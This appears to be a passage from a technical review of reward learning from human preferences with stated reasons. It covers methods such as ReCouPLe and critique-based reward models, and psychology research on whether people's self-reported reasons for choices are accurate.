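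In a separate test with deliberately vague instructions, the language model failed to mark about 9% of the relevant numbers. With correct marks, the penalty version had 59% less regret in tests on a real robot than the program that only received the instruction. The reduction was 45% when the language model supplied the marks.

*CIVIL* (2025) similarly treats whatever a teacher doesn't point out in a demonstration as probably irrelevant. The teacher identifies the important objects with physical markers and spoken or written instructions, and the program masks the rest of the robot's camera images. If the teacher misses an important object, the problem is greater here because the program removes that object from the images.

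Swapping is more like the penalty, because it pushes a weight towards zero but lets other answers pull it back. However, a single description can add 15 labels that all depend on the same inference. If each label counts as much as a real choice, the person may need to answer many more questions to correct one omission. A designer could give the artificial pairs less weight, especially if the person might have forgotten to mention a feature.

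Merker and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The higher the estimate, the more strongly their robot's starting belief pulls that feature's weight towards zero. In simulations, this alone improved on standard question selection, though the improvement was larger when the program also corrected for neglected features. Similarly, a person who doesn't mention a feature may not care about it or may not have been paying attention to it, and only the first is a reason to reduce its weight.

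### Preferences that don't divide into features

Some preferences can't be explained one feature at a time. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't care about the bounciness, colour or size of balls in general. Asking this person which ball's bounciness they prefer would produce a meaningless answer.

If this person names no features, swapping produces contradictory labels. With six features there would be 63 new pairs. In one of them, the program would have swapped every feature, turning the football into the basketball and vice versa. It would then label the basketball as better, contradicting the person's choice. The other 62 pairs would contradict one another in the same way. A program should therefore keep the original comparison and skip the swaps when someone names no features.

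Preferences can also depend on a combination of features. For example, a passenger may enjoy speed on an empty motorway but dislike it in town. They can't say which car's speed they prefer without knowing where each car is driving, and if the program swaps only the speeds, it may create a combination they dislike.

In 2026, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues adapted the feature loss as a baseline, leaving out the swapping. They point out that the original method also needs a structured list of features. This is a practical problem for written answers. A program can swap the colours of two mushrooms, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't simply swap how toxic two texts are.

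*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers so that they differ mainly in one important attribute. The rewriting may also make accidental changes, such as adding bullet points. To stop the reward function from learning to favour bullet points, the method also pairs two answers with a new question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. The important attribute is irrelevant to the new question, so neither answer should score higher because of its formatting.

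Labeling two options as tied requires a stronger assumption than labeling a swapped pair. If the named feature contributes 3 to the preferred option's lead and an unmentioned one contributes 2, swapping the unmentioned feature still leaves the preferred option ahead by 1, so the label is correct. But if the program made two copies of the preferred option that differed only in the unmentioned feature and labeled them equal, that label would be wrong. Ties are therefore better suited to features that a designer knows are irrelevant than to features that a person didn't mention.

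## Learning from reason labels and free-text reasons

To swap the colours of two mushrooms, a program needs an input labelled as colour. A neural network that scores camera images or written answers works instead with many internal numbers that nobody has named, so if a person says "because the box is larger", the program can't look up "larger" and raise its weight.

Hwang and colleagues address this with ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning), which converts the person's sentence into a vector in the same space as the network's own representations.

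### Turning a reason into a direction

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text or a trajectory, and it can be pictured as an arrow. ReCouPLe uses the language model T5 to embed the task description, such as "pick up larger cube to target sphere", and the reason, such as "cube is larger". A second network, the only part that is trained, embeds each trajectory as a list of the same length.

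If φ is the embedding of the trajectory and θ that of the task description, the reward is:

R = φ·θ = φ₁θ₁ + φ₂θ₂ + … + φₙθₙ

This has the same form as the linear reward for cars, except that the network learns the features φ and the task description supplies the weights θ.

ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's arrow into a part that runs along the reason's arrow, ψ, and a part at right angles to it, much as a walk to the north-east splits into a northward and an eastward part:

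φ_along = [(φ·ψ) / (ψ·ψ)] ψ

φ_across = φ − φ_along

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way, into R_along and R_across, which add up to R.

Substituting the first formula into the reward gives R_along = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / (ψ·ψ). The factor ψ·θ measures how closely the reason and the task description align. If they were at right angles, R_along would be zero for every trajectory, and the reason could not explain any choice. That is unlikely when the reason is "cube is larger" and the task description also mentions a larger cube, but it could be a problem when the reason has little to do with the task's wording.

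### Making the reason explain the choice

Training adjusts the trajectory network to reduce a loss with several terms. The *reason loss* is the ordinary comparison loss, calculated from R_along alone. If the person prefers A to B, it is:

reason loss = −log σ(R_along(A) − R_along(B))

Here σ(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−x)], the Bradley-Terry formula written in terms of the difference in reward. The term pushes the network to use the reason's direction to encode something that predicts the choice. With this term alone, other properties can still add to the preferred option's lead through R_across, so Hwang and colleagues add a second term, in one of two variants.

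The equality variant penalises any difference across the reason:

equality loss = [R_across(A) − R_across(B)]²

The inequality variant only asks that the lead along the reason exceed the lead across it:

inequality loss = −log σ([R_along(A) − R_along(B)] − [R_across(A) − R_across(B)]) + ordinary comparison loss

The table shows three ways a network could give A the same total lead of 2 over B. The last column leaves out the ordinary comparison loss, which is in the second column.

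| A's lead along / across the reason | Comparison loss | Reason loss | Equality loss | Inequality loss (first term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.44 | 0.91 |
| 1.6 / 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 / 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

Plain comparisons can't distinguish the three, while every other term favours the network that explains the choice by the stated reason.

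A last term, the ratio term, prevents the network from moving the entire reward into the direction of the reason:

ratio loss = max(0, |R_along| / (|R_along| + |R_across|) − α)

The ratio term is zero as long as the share of the reward along the reason stays below a chosen limit α. It is compatible with the equality loss because two trajectories can have equal, nonzero rewards orthogonal to the reason. For example, both might show the arm gripping a cube properly.

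Like swapping, these terms depend on an assumption about what the person left out. The equality variant assumes that everything unmentioned cancels out, and the inequality variant assumes that the stated reason outweighs the rest combined. In the earlier example with contributions of 3, 2 and 2, a person who names only the top feature breaks both assumptions, because the other two add up to 4, which is neither zero nor less than 3. Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality variant when a few reasons recur and the options differ little in other ways, and the inequality variant when many different reasons are plausible.

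### Why the method needs more than one task

At the start of training, the trajectory network has not learned what "larger" looks like. If every comparison showed a large red box and a small blue one, the network could satisfy all of these terms by encoding redness along the direction for "cube is larger", and the sentence alone would not be enough to separate size from color.

Using the same sentence in another task where the colours are reversed can resolve the ambiguity. Redness then predicts the choice in one task and blueness in the other, but size predicts it in both, so a direction shared by the two tasks can only represent size. Plain comparisons from both tasks contain the same conflict between colours, but a network trained on comparisons alone also receives the task description, so it can learn to prefer red cubes when picking and blue ones when placing.

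Hwang and colleagues ran their main test in a simulator, where a robot arm handles the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training data for the Pick and Pull tasks, and always blue for Place and Push. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, all with the reason "cube is larger". The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each learned reward function still scored the preferred trajectory higher.

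| Training | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 0.540 | 0.830 |
| Comparisons, both tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Both tasks, simpler use of reasons | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe with inequality | 0.633 | 0.807 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe with equality | 0.820 | 0.940 |

With the original colours, every method scored at least 0.94, so an ordinary validation test would not have revealed the difference. The simpler method of using reasons adapts Peng and colleagues' feature loss. It trains φ·ψ to predict the choice but doesn't make the reward depend on φ·ψ, so the reward can still depend on colour.

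The equality variant did better than the inequality variant because one reason explained every choice and little else differed between the two trajectories being compared.

### Four tasks, and camera images

The advantage shrank when the researchers trained on all four tasks together. On Pull, the equality variant scored 0.860, below both the simpler use of reasons (0.913) and plain comparisons (0.907). The 0.913 is hard to interpret, since the same method scored only 0.700 on Pull with the original colours. Averaged over the four tasks, however, the equality variant scored 0.88 and plain comparisons 0.86. On this test, training on more varied comparisons gave most of the benefit of using reasons.

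Reasons helped much more when the network had to work from camera images than in the first experiments, where it received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. With images, reward functions learned from plain comparisons on a single task scored 0.167 on Pick and 0.053 on Pull after the swap, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so they were following colour. Across four tasks, the average was 0.71 for plain comparisons, 0.89 for the simpler use of reasons and 0.99 for the equality variant. The image results are more relevant to a robot that has to learn from what it sees, because a network that receives size as an input has already been given one of the features it would otherwise have to find.

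### What each part contributes

Hwang and colleagues also tested their method without the equality loss. With two tasks, average accuracy after the colour swap fell from 0.872 to 0.726. Training on plain comparisons from both tasks gave an average of 0.710, so the reason loss alone added very little. Nearly all the benefit came from the equality loss, which assumes that whatever the person didn't mention made no difference.

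After removing the equality loss, the researchers also removed the ratio term, which left accuracy at 0.727. They didn't remove the ratio term on its own, so the test doesn't show how much it adds to the full method.

When they gave reasons for only 25% of the pairs, accuracy on Pick was 0.783, compared with 0.820 when every pair had one. Accuracy on Place stayed at 0.940. This suggests that people wouldn't need to explain every choice, but the test was easy because every reason was the same sentence. The network received it 250 times per task instead of 1,000. If each pair had its own reason, leaving out three-quarters of them could lose much more information.

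On Pick, collecting ten times as many comparisons did not make up for the lack of reasons. The equality variant scored 0.733 with 200 explained comparisons per task, while plain comparisons scored 0.693 with 2,000. The scores were closer on Place, where plain comparisons did slightly better, scoring 0.767 with 2,000 against the equality variant's 0.747 with 200.

### Reasons that differ from pair to pair

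A second set of experiments used a wider range of reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly" and "pushes puck closer to goal". The simulator's true reward was a weighted sum, so the researchers could calculate how much each component contributed to the preferred trajectory's lead in reward. They sampled the reason from a softmax over these contributions. A component that counted against the preferred trajectory was therefore an unlikely reason, which avoids the problem with disliked features in Basu and colleagues' formula.

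In one experiment, preferred trajectories in the Push task had a blue background and the others had a grey one. The colours were reversed in Push-Wall, where a wall stands in the way. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, plain comparisons from both tasks scored 0.367 on Push and 0.227 on Push-Wall. The inequality variant scored 0.793 and 0.900, ahead of the equality variant at 0.713 and 0.760. Because the reasons differed between pairs, it was no longer realistic to assume that everything else cancelled out.

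In another experiment, the network was trained on three tasks and tested on a fourth, picking up a puck and placing it with no wall in the way. Training on plain comparisons gave a score of 0.547, close to guessing. The equality variant reached 0.663 and the inequality variant 0.627, though the test had only 100 pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Testing on a new task is still useful, because a passenger who says "it kept its distance" in one traffic situation presumably wants the car to keep its distance in the next.

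### Reasons that could not be wrong

In all of these experiments, a program rather than people produced the preferences and the explanations. In the cube tasks the reason was always true and complete, and in the puck tasks it came from the true contributions. The results show what a network can gain from accurate reasons, but the experiments did not test how accurate people's reasons are.

Hwang and colleagues replaced "cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases, including negative ones such as "smaller cube is not picked", and the equality variant's accuracy on Pick rose from 0.820 to 0.867. But every paraphrase was true of its pair. A mistaken reason could do damage, because the equality loss trains the network to ignore whatever the person didn't mention. If people kept saying "it was the red one" when size had driven their choice, the network would learn to ignore size. The researchers acknowledge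 that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain.

### Predicting the labels people pick

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used reasons from people. Their simulated robot drives off-road to a goal while avoiding obstacles. A person watches two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, picks the better one, and ticks one or more *reason labels* from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The dataset contains 350 of these comparisons, 90% of them for training.

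The network has a shared first layer and two outputs. One output gives a reward for each step of a trajectory, and the other gives the probability that the person ticked each label for the clip they preferred. The training loss is:

loss = preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation

The reason loss is high when the predicted labels differ from the ticked ones. The regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next.

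This method ties the reward to the reason less closely than ReCouPLe does. Predicting "safe clearance" forces the shared layer to represent clearance, but the reward output need not use that information. The second output also takes only the preferred clip as input, although "shorter path" compares the two clips.

The researchers added the learned reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2, to a standard reward for reaching the goal safely, and trained driving policies on the sum. They measured how often the robot reached the goal without a collision. Three people also compared pairs of trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them.

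| Reward model learned from | Success (weight 0.1) | Success (weight 0.2) | Blind preference (weight 0.1) | Blind preference (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

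Adding reasons to the choices improved every score and roughly doubled or tripled the blind ratings. But regularisation without reasons did at least as well. With regularisation, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other, and left the blind ratings almost unchanged.

A likely explanation is that 315 training questions are few enough for a network to fit accidental details, and that any extra demand on the shared layer makes this harder. If so, the labels may have helped mainly by restraining the network, regardless of their content. Shuffling the labels between questions would test this, because shuffled labels should help just as much if their content doesn't matter. One hint that the content did matter is that policies trained with both reasons and regularisation kept the greatest distance from obstacles at both weights, and "safe clearance" was one of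 the labels. The differences in distance are small compared with the variation between runs at the lower weight, but about as large as that variation or larger at the higher weight.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses the reason for a choice to set the strength of the preference. Users compare clips of a racing car and say whether each clip was safe. If the rejected clip was unsafe, the training target is a 100% probability of choosing the other one. If the reason was something else, the target can be 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% target corresponds to a reward advantage of log 3, or about 1.1. No finite advantage reaches 100%, so training on that target keeps widening the gap between the two rewards.

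In experiments with real users, these justifications made the car's driving significantly safer, or improved the particular kind of safety the user had asked for, though performance sometimes fell. The method doesn't identify what made a clip unsafe, so the network has to infer it from the clips. A spurious feature that accompanies the unsafe clips could still mislead the network, and more strongly than it would without the justifications.

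### Written reasons for choices between answers

Developers of language models have the largest collections of people's reasons for their preferences. In the PRISM dataset, participants rated a fixed list of attributes, but some newer datasets ask annotators to explain each preference in their own words. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes its dataset as the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications. Three to five annotators judged most pairs of answers, and 7,118 pairs remained after the researchers removed those on which annotators disagreed too much or had no clear preference overall.

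The first results were discouraging because training on justifications lowered the overall score. The researchers trained one language model in different ways and tested each version on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two answers. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5. A version trained to write only which answer was better scored 90.0, and one trained to write the annotators' justifications before its verdict scored 88.1. The justifications raised the score on difficult chat questions from 80.0 to 82.2 but lowered it on mathematics and code from 90.9 to 84.9.

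The training method may be part of the problem, because it rewards a model for reproducing an annotator's text word by word, and the verdict is only a small part of that text. Since then, researchers have mostly had the model write its own critique of the two answers and graded it against the human one.

Critiques are worth grading because a model choosing between two answers can easily pick the right one for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with the human-written ones in the HelpSteer3 dataset. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as the human annotators, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The rate was 44% for a smaller model trained specifically as a judge.

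In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second answer because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second answer, but it praised the emoji and the answer's statement that it was under 100 characters. It made the same choice as the expert for the wrong reasons, like a robot that chooses the large box because it is red.

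### What training on human critiques achieved

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a bonus to the training reward when a model picks the right answer and its critique also includes the main points of the human critique. Rewarding only correct choices gave 71.3% accuracy on HelpSteer3, and adding the bonus raised it to 73.8%. The bonus also improved results on six other benchmarks by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

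The bonus worked only when it covered all the training data. Using it only for pairs with human critiques, and rewarding the model for correct choices alone on the rest, worked worse than ignoring the critiques. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without critiques. ReCouPLe, by contrast, lost little performance when it had only 25% of the reasons.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* split each human explanation into separate points and rewarded the model for matching them one by one. The average score on two difficult benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

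They also measured how training on choices alone affects a model's reasons. Before training, the model's critiques contained 25% of the points human annotators had made. After training on correct choices alone, the share fell to 21%, while training on choices and reasons raised it to 37%. Without a reward for good reasons, the model increasingly praised the winner without comparing it to the loser. On creative writing, which a different group had annotated, the share rose only from 24% to 25% with reasons, so the model had learned little about what mattered to this second group.

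*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, found smaller benefits. It trained two base models on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Adding a reward for consistency with human reasons | 65.9% | 66.6% |
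| Adding a reward for similar critiques, predicted where there is no human one | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitation helped one model and harmed the other. The two earlier ways of rewarding good reasons did about as well as ignoring reasons. The first of these nearly matched a method that used all 60,000 pairs, even though it could use only the 12,000 with critiques.

EnGRICH gained about three percentage points by learning to write a checklist for each pair. One helper model learns from human critiques which points a good critique should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is:

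score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong therefore scores 4/7, or 0.57. The model receives this score as a bonus when it picks the right answer. If all its attempts at a pair fail, it tries again with the checklist and the marks, but without the right answer.

Most of this benefit came from pairs without human critiques. When Li and colleagues used the checklists only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the larger model averaged 67.4%, the same as with no reasons. The human critiques were useful because a model could learn from them what people tend to look for and apply it to other pairs. How much of the improvement comes from people is less clear, since a stronger language model turned their critiques into the first checklists and may have added its own knowledge.

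### Reasons a model writes after seeing the choice

Because collecting reasons from people is expensive, some researchers have a model write them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for generated images in *RationalRewards*. They started with about 80,000 comparisons that had no explanations. For each one, they told a large model which image the person had preferred and asked it to justify that preference on aspects such as visual quality and how well the image followed the request.

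To filter the justifications, they showed the model each one without the person's choice and asked it to infer which image the person had chosen. About 72% of the justifications passed. A smaller model then learned to write both the justification and the verdict without seeing the choice.

In a test of image editing, the smaller model's judgments matched people's on 80.1% of comparisons, compared with 62.8% for the same model trained on the larger model's output without this procedure. Writing out reasons can therefore help a model predict people's choices even if no person gave those reasons.

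The filter checks whether a justification predicts the choice, but a spurious feature also predicts it. If a model learns that someone preferred the large red box to the small blue one, it might write that red is easier to see. This would pass the filter because anyone reading it would correctly guess that the person chose the red box.

Models also can't be relied on to arrive at the reasons people had. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points in human explanations. The models weren't given the person's preferred answer, and having it might have helped. But several good explanations often fit the same choice, so the choice alone doesn't show which one the person had in mind.

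In the example of cars A and B, the passenger's answer of "clearance" moved the belief from 50/50 to about 82/18. If the reason comes instead from a model that sees only the two cars and the choice of A, the belief should stay at 50/50, because the model would have been just as likely to write "clearance" for a passenger who mostly wants speed. The model could draw on what passengers usually want, but a designer could build that into the starting belief without asking for a reason.

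## Whether people know why they chose

A language model that sees only a passenger's choice can write a plausible reason for it, but that reason adds no evidence about how the passenger weighs the features. People may explain their own choices in much the same way, by inferring what would probably lead someone to choose as they did. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often this happens.

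### Reasons built from plausible theories

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the most influential case against self-reported reasons. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

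In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning pairs like "ocean-moon" raised the average frequency of the related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" or said that they liked the box.

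People also named influences that had no effect. In a study with 152 students, some read a novel extract that included a description of a messy crib, and others read the extract without it. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at how they reached it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may be relying on a general belief about why people enjoy parties, after a quick check that none of their enemies had come. On this account, the reasons people give are sometimes correct, but only when the true cause happens to be plausible.

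Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction with a job application. They gave readers different versions of a woman's file, varying whether it mentioned each of five details, such as that she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. This let them measure how much each detail changed the average rating. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them, and separate observers who had not seen the file predicted how much each would matter.

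| Judgment about the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where most people know what should count, and the observers were just as accurate. For the other judgments, both groups seem to have relied on the same mistaken theories. But each correlation is based on only five details, so a value of 0.11 is compatible with almost any true correlation. The researchers also compared group averages, which can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced them.

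The other experiments have limits too, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A reason can also be true but incomplete. If the word pairs raised the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave it would have given it anyway, and "My mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation for them.

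The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could be aware of deciding without knowing what caused the outcome. This may defend introspection in general, but it doesn't show that people can answer the feature question, which asks about a cause.

In the stocking study, the identical stockings have a difference of zero on every feature, so the feature formula assigns the same probability to every named feature. The answer "sheerness" would therefore leave the program's belief unchanged. But real options nearly always differ. If a passenger picks the clip on the right because of its position and then says "clearance", the program will increase its estimate of how much clearance matters. A designer can reduce this problem by randomising which option appears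 on which side, so that position doesn't consistently favour the same feature.

### Explaining a choice someone did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

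People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when the faces were dissimilar and people could look as long as they liked, they noticed no more than 27%. Including the swaps that people reported afterwards, the overall total was no more than 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Independent raters found the reasons for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some reasons cited a feature that only the swapped face had, so they could not have explained the original choice. Others clearly came from the original choice. For example, one person held a picture of a solemn-looking woman and said they had picked her because she smiled.

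Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with pairs of AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs. On four of the trials, the page asking for their reasons showed the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. The workers detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that linked the name to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only in that response.

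This task made the swaps especially hard to notice. The page showed only one response, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Many preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. An interface that keeps both options on screen and marks the chosen one would remove much of this difficulty.

Both experiments show that a detailed, confident reason can be false, so a program can't use detail or confidence to decide which reasons to trust. They don't show how often people are wrong about choices they really made. Someone holding the wrong photograph can easily describe what they see in it, but someone answering an ordinary follow-up question is looking at the option they chose. They may still be describing that option's good points rather than remembering why they chose it. With car C, both kinds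 of answer would sound the same because speed was its only advantage.

### Checking reports against many choices

To test how well people know the weight they give each feature, researchers ask a person to make many choices, estimate the weights that best predict those choices, and then ask the person how much each feature mattered. They usually measure accuracy by the correlation between the estimated and reported weights.

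Suppose a passenger's choices imply weights of 0.6 on clearance, 0.3 on speed and 0.1 on lane-keeping. The table compares two reports the passenger might give.

| Source of the weights | Clearance | Speed | Lane-keeping | Correlation with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from choices | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| A roughly accurate report | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| A report that swaps clearance and speed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

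A low correlation doesn't always mean the person lacks self-knowledge. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that the person may have chosen inconsistently, or that the researchers may have measured something other than what the person was reporting.

The researchers may also have assumed the wrong way of choosing. A passenger might count how many features each car is better on, so that a lead of 1 km/h counts as much as a lead of 30 km/h. A linear reward multiplies each weight by the size of the difference, so it may misestimate this passenger's weights, which would make an honest report look inaccurate.

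### Choosing homes and films

According to *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), researchers in the 1970s and 1980s wrongly assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes and added them up. The paper's five studies, with 1,144 people in total, allowed for different strategies.

In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options described in a table of nine attributes. Two used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it afterwards.

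Morris and colleagues then fitted models of six possible methods to each person's choices. A person could give each attribute its own weight, count several attributes equally, or use only one. In each case, they could consider how much the options differed on an attribute or only which option was better on it. Only 40% of participants used the full method, with separate weights and the sizes of the differences.

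Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about, and picked the one they had used most. They also read descriptions of the shortcuts and said whether they had used them.

| Choices | Average correlation of reported and estimated weights | Excluding people who used one attribute | Top three attributes only | Share who reported their method correctly |
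|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than experts expected. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. People knew less about their method than about their weights, but still did better than the 17% expected from guessing.

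In the other two studies, one about homes and one about films, Morris and colleagues tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that an observer would do just as well. Each observer saw all the choices one person had made and earned a bonus for accurately reporting that person's weights. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus, but their reports were still more accurate, with an average correlation that was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

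This comparison matters for reward learning because a program can have the same information as an observer. It already has the person's choices, and a designer can put general knowledge about what people want into its starting belief. A person's reasons add only what the person knows beyond that. Morris and colleagues' observers saw 100 choices, so reasons might add more when a program has only ten.

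Morris and colleagues think people probably gained this advantage by introspection, but can't rule out other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier decisions. A program can use an accurate report either way.

Accuracy varied greatly between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. It wasn't predicted by questionnaires about self-insight, a test of reasoning ability, or experience with the kind of choice, so a program can't identify reliable reporters by asking people how well they know themselves. It would have to compare each person's reasons with their choices and estimate a separate β_f for each person, which takes many answers.

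The results are encouraging for the feature question, but Morris and colleagues asked about weights over 100 choices, whereas the feature question asks what mattered most in one. Someone might know that they generally care most about clearance and give that answer even for a pair in which speed mattered more to their choice.

The other difference is that the table listed every attribute and its value before people chose. Someone watching two clips of a car has to notice the clearance and speed for themselves. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of less explicit attributes. This could also explain much of the conflict with Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants overlooked influences, such as position and word pairs, that wouldn't be listed in a table as reasons to choose.

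### Attributes people say they ignored

Economists run a similar check when people in choice experiments report which attributes they ignored. They estimate an attribute's weight separately for people who say they ignored it and people who say they used it. If the reports are accurate, the weight should be zero among people who say they ignored the attribute.

Suppose the choices of passengers who say they considered speed imply a weight of 0.4 on speed, and the choices of those who say they ignored it imply a weight of 0.1. The reports are informative, but setting the second group's weight to zero would be a mistake. The research on non-attendance described earlier found broadly this pattern.

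People can also look more insightful than they are because they know what they ignored. Suppose someone gives two attributes weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and ignores the other seven. If they report the seven zeros correctly but swap the other two weights, they name the wrong attribute as most important, yet the correlation between their reported and actual weights across all nine is still 0.90.

Morris and colleagues checked for this by dropping every attribute that a person reported giving almost no weight. The average correlations were 0.75 and 0.80 for homes and 0.51 for films, so people also knew a good deal about the attributes they had used. When the researchers kept only each person's top three attributes, the correlation for films fell to 0.42. This comparison is the closest to the feature question, and it suggests that people often misrank their main reasons when the options are as complex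 as films.

### Reasons for preferring an AI response

Chen and colleagues studied a less controlled choice by reanalysing the PRISM dataset. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants rated their top response on seven attributes, such as factuality, and rated how important each attribute had been in choosing it. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

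The researchers measured 12 features of each response's text. Seven were meant to match the attributes in the survey. For example, they used the count of numbers and capitalised words per 100 words to represent factuality. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length, lists and headings, and phrases that refuse a request.

Length had the strongest link with the ratings. Among responses to the same message, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after accounting for the other features, the model and the order of the responses. The same increase in similarity to the user's message, the measure of helpfulness, went with a rating 3.69 points higher. For cautious phrases, the measure of safety, there was almost no difference.

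Chen and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave with the measured features of the text and with the participants' own ratings of its quality. The table shows how much a reason's importance rose, in standard deviations, with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

| Compared with the importance of the reason | Text features only | Text features and perceived quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature meant to match the attribute | 0.031 | 0.013 |
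| Length | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Perceived quality on the same attribute | Not included | 0.55 |

Participants who thought a response was very factual usually said that factuality was an important reason for choosing it. The reasons people gave depended very little on whether the response was longer than the others or contained more numbers and names.

The strong link with perceived quality is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants gave both ratings at the same time, about the same response, using similarly worded questions. They may also have decided afterwards that a response they liked must have been factual. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students who saw a teacher behave coldly disliked his accent and appearance more than did students who saw him behave warmly. The first group said these features had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact their opinion of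 him had lowered their ratings of the features.

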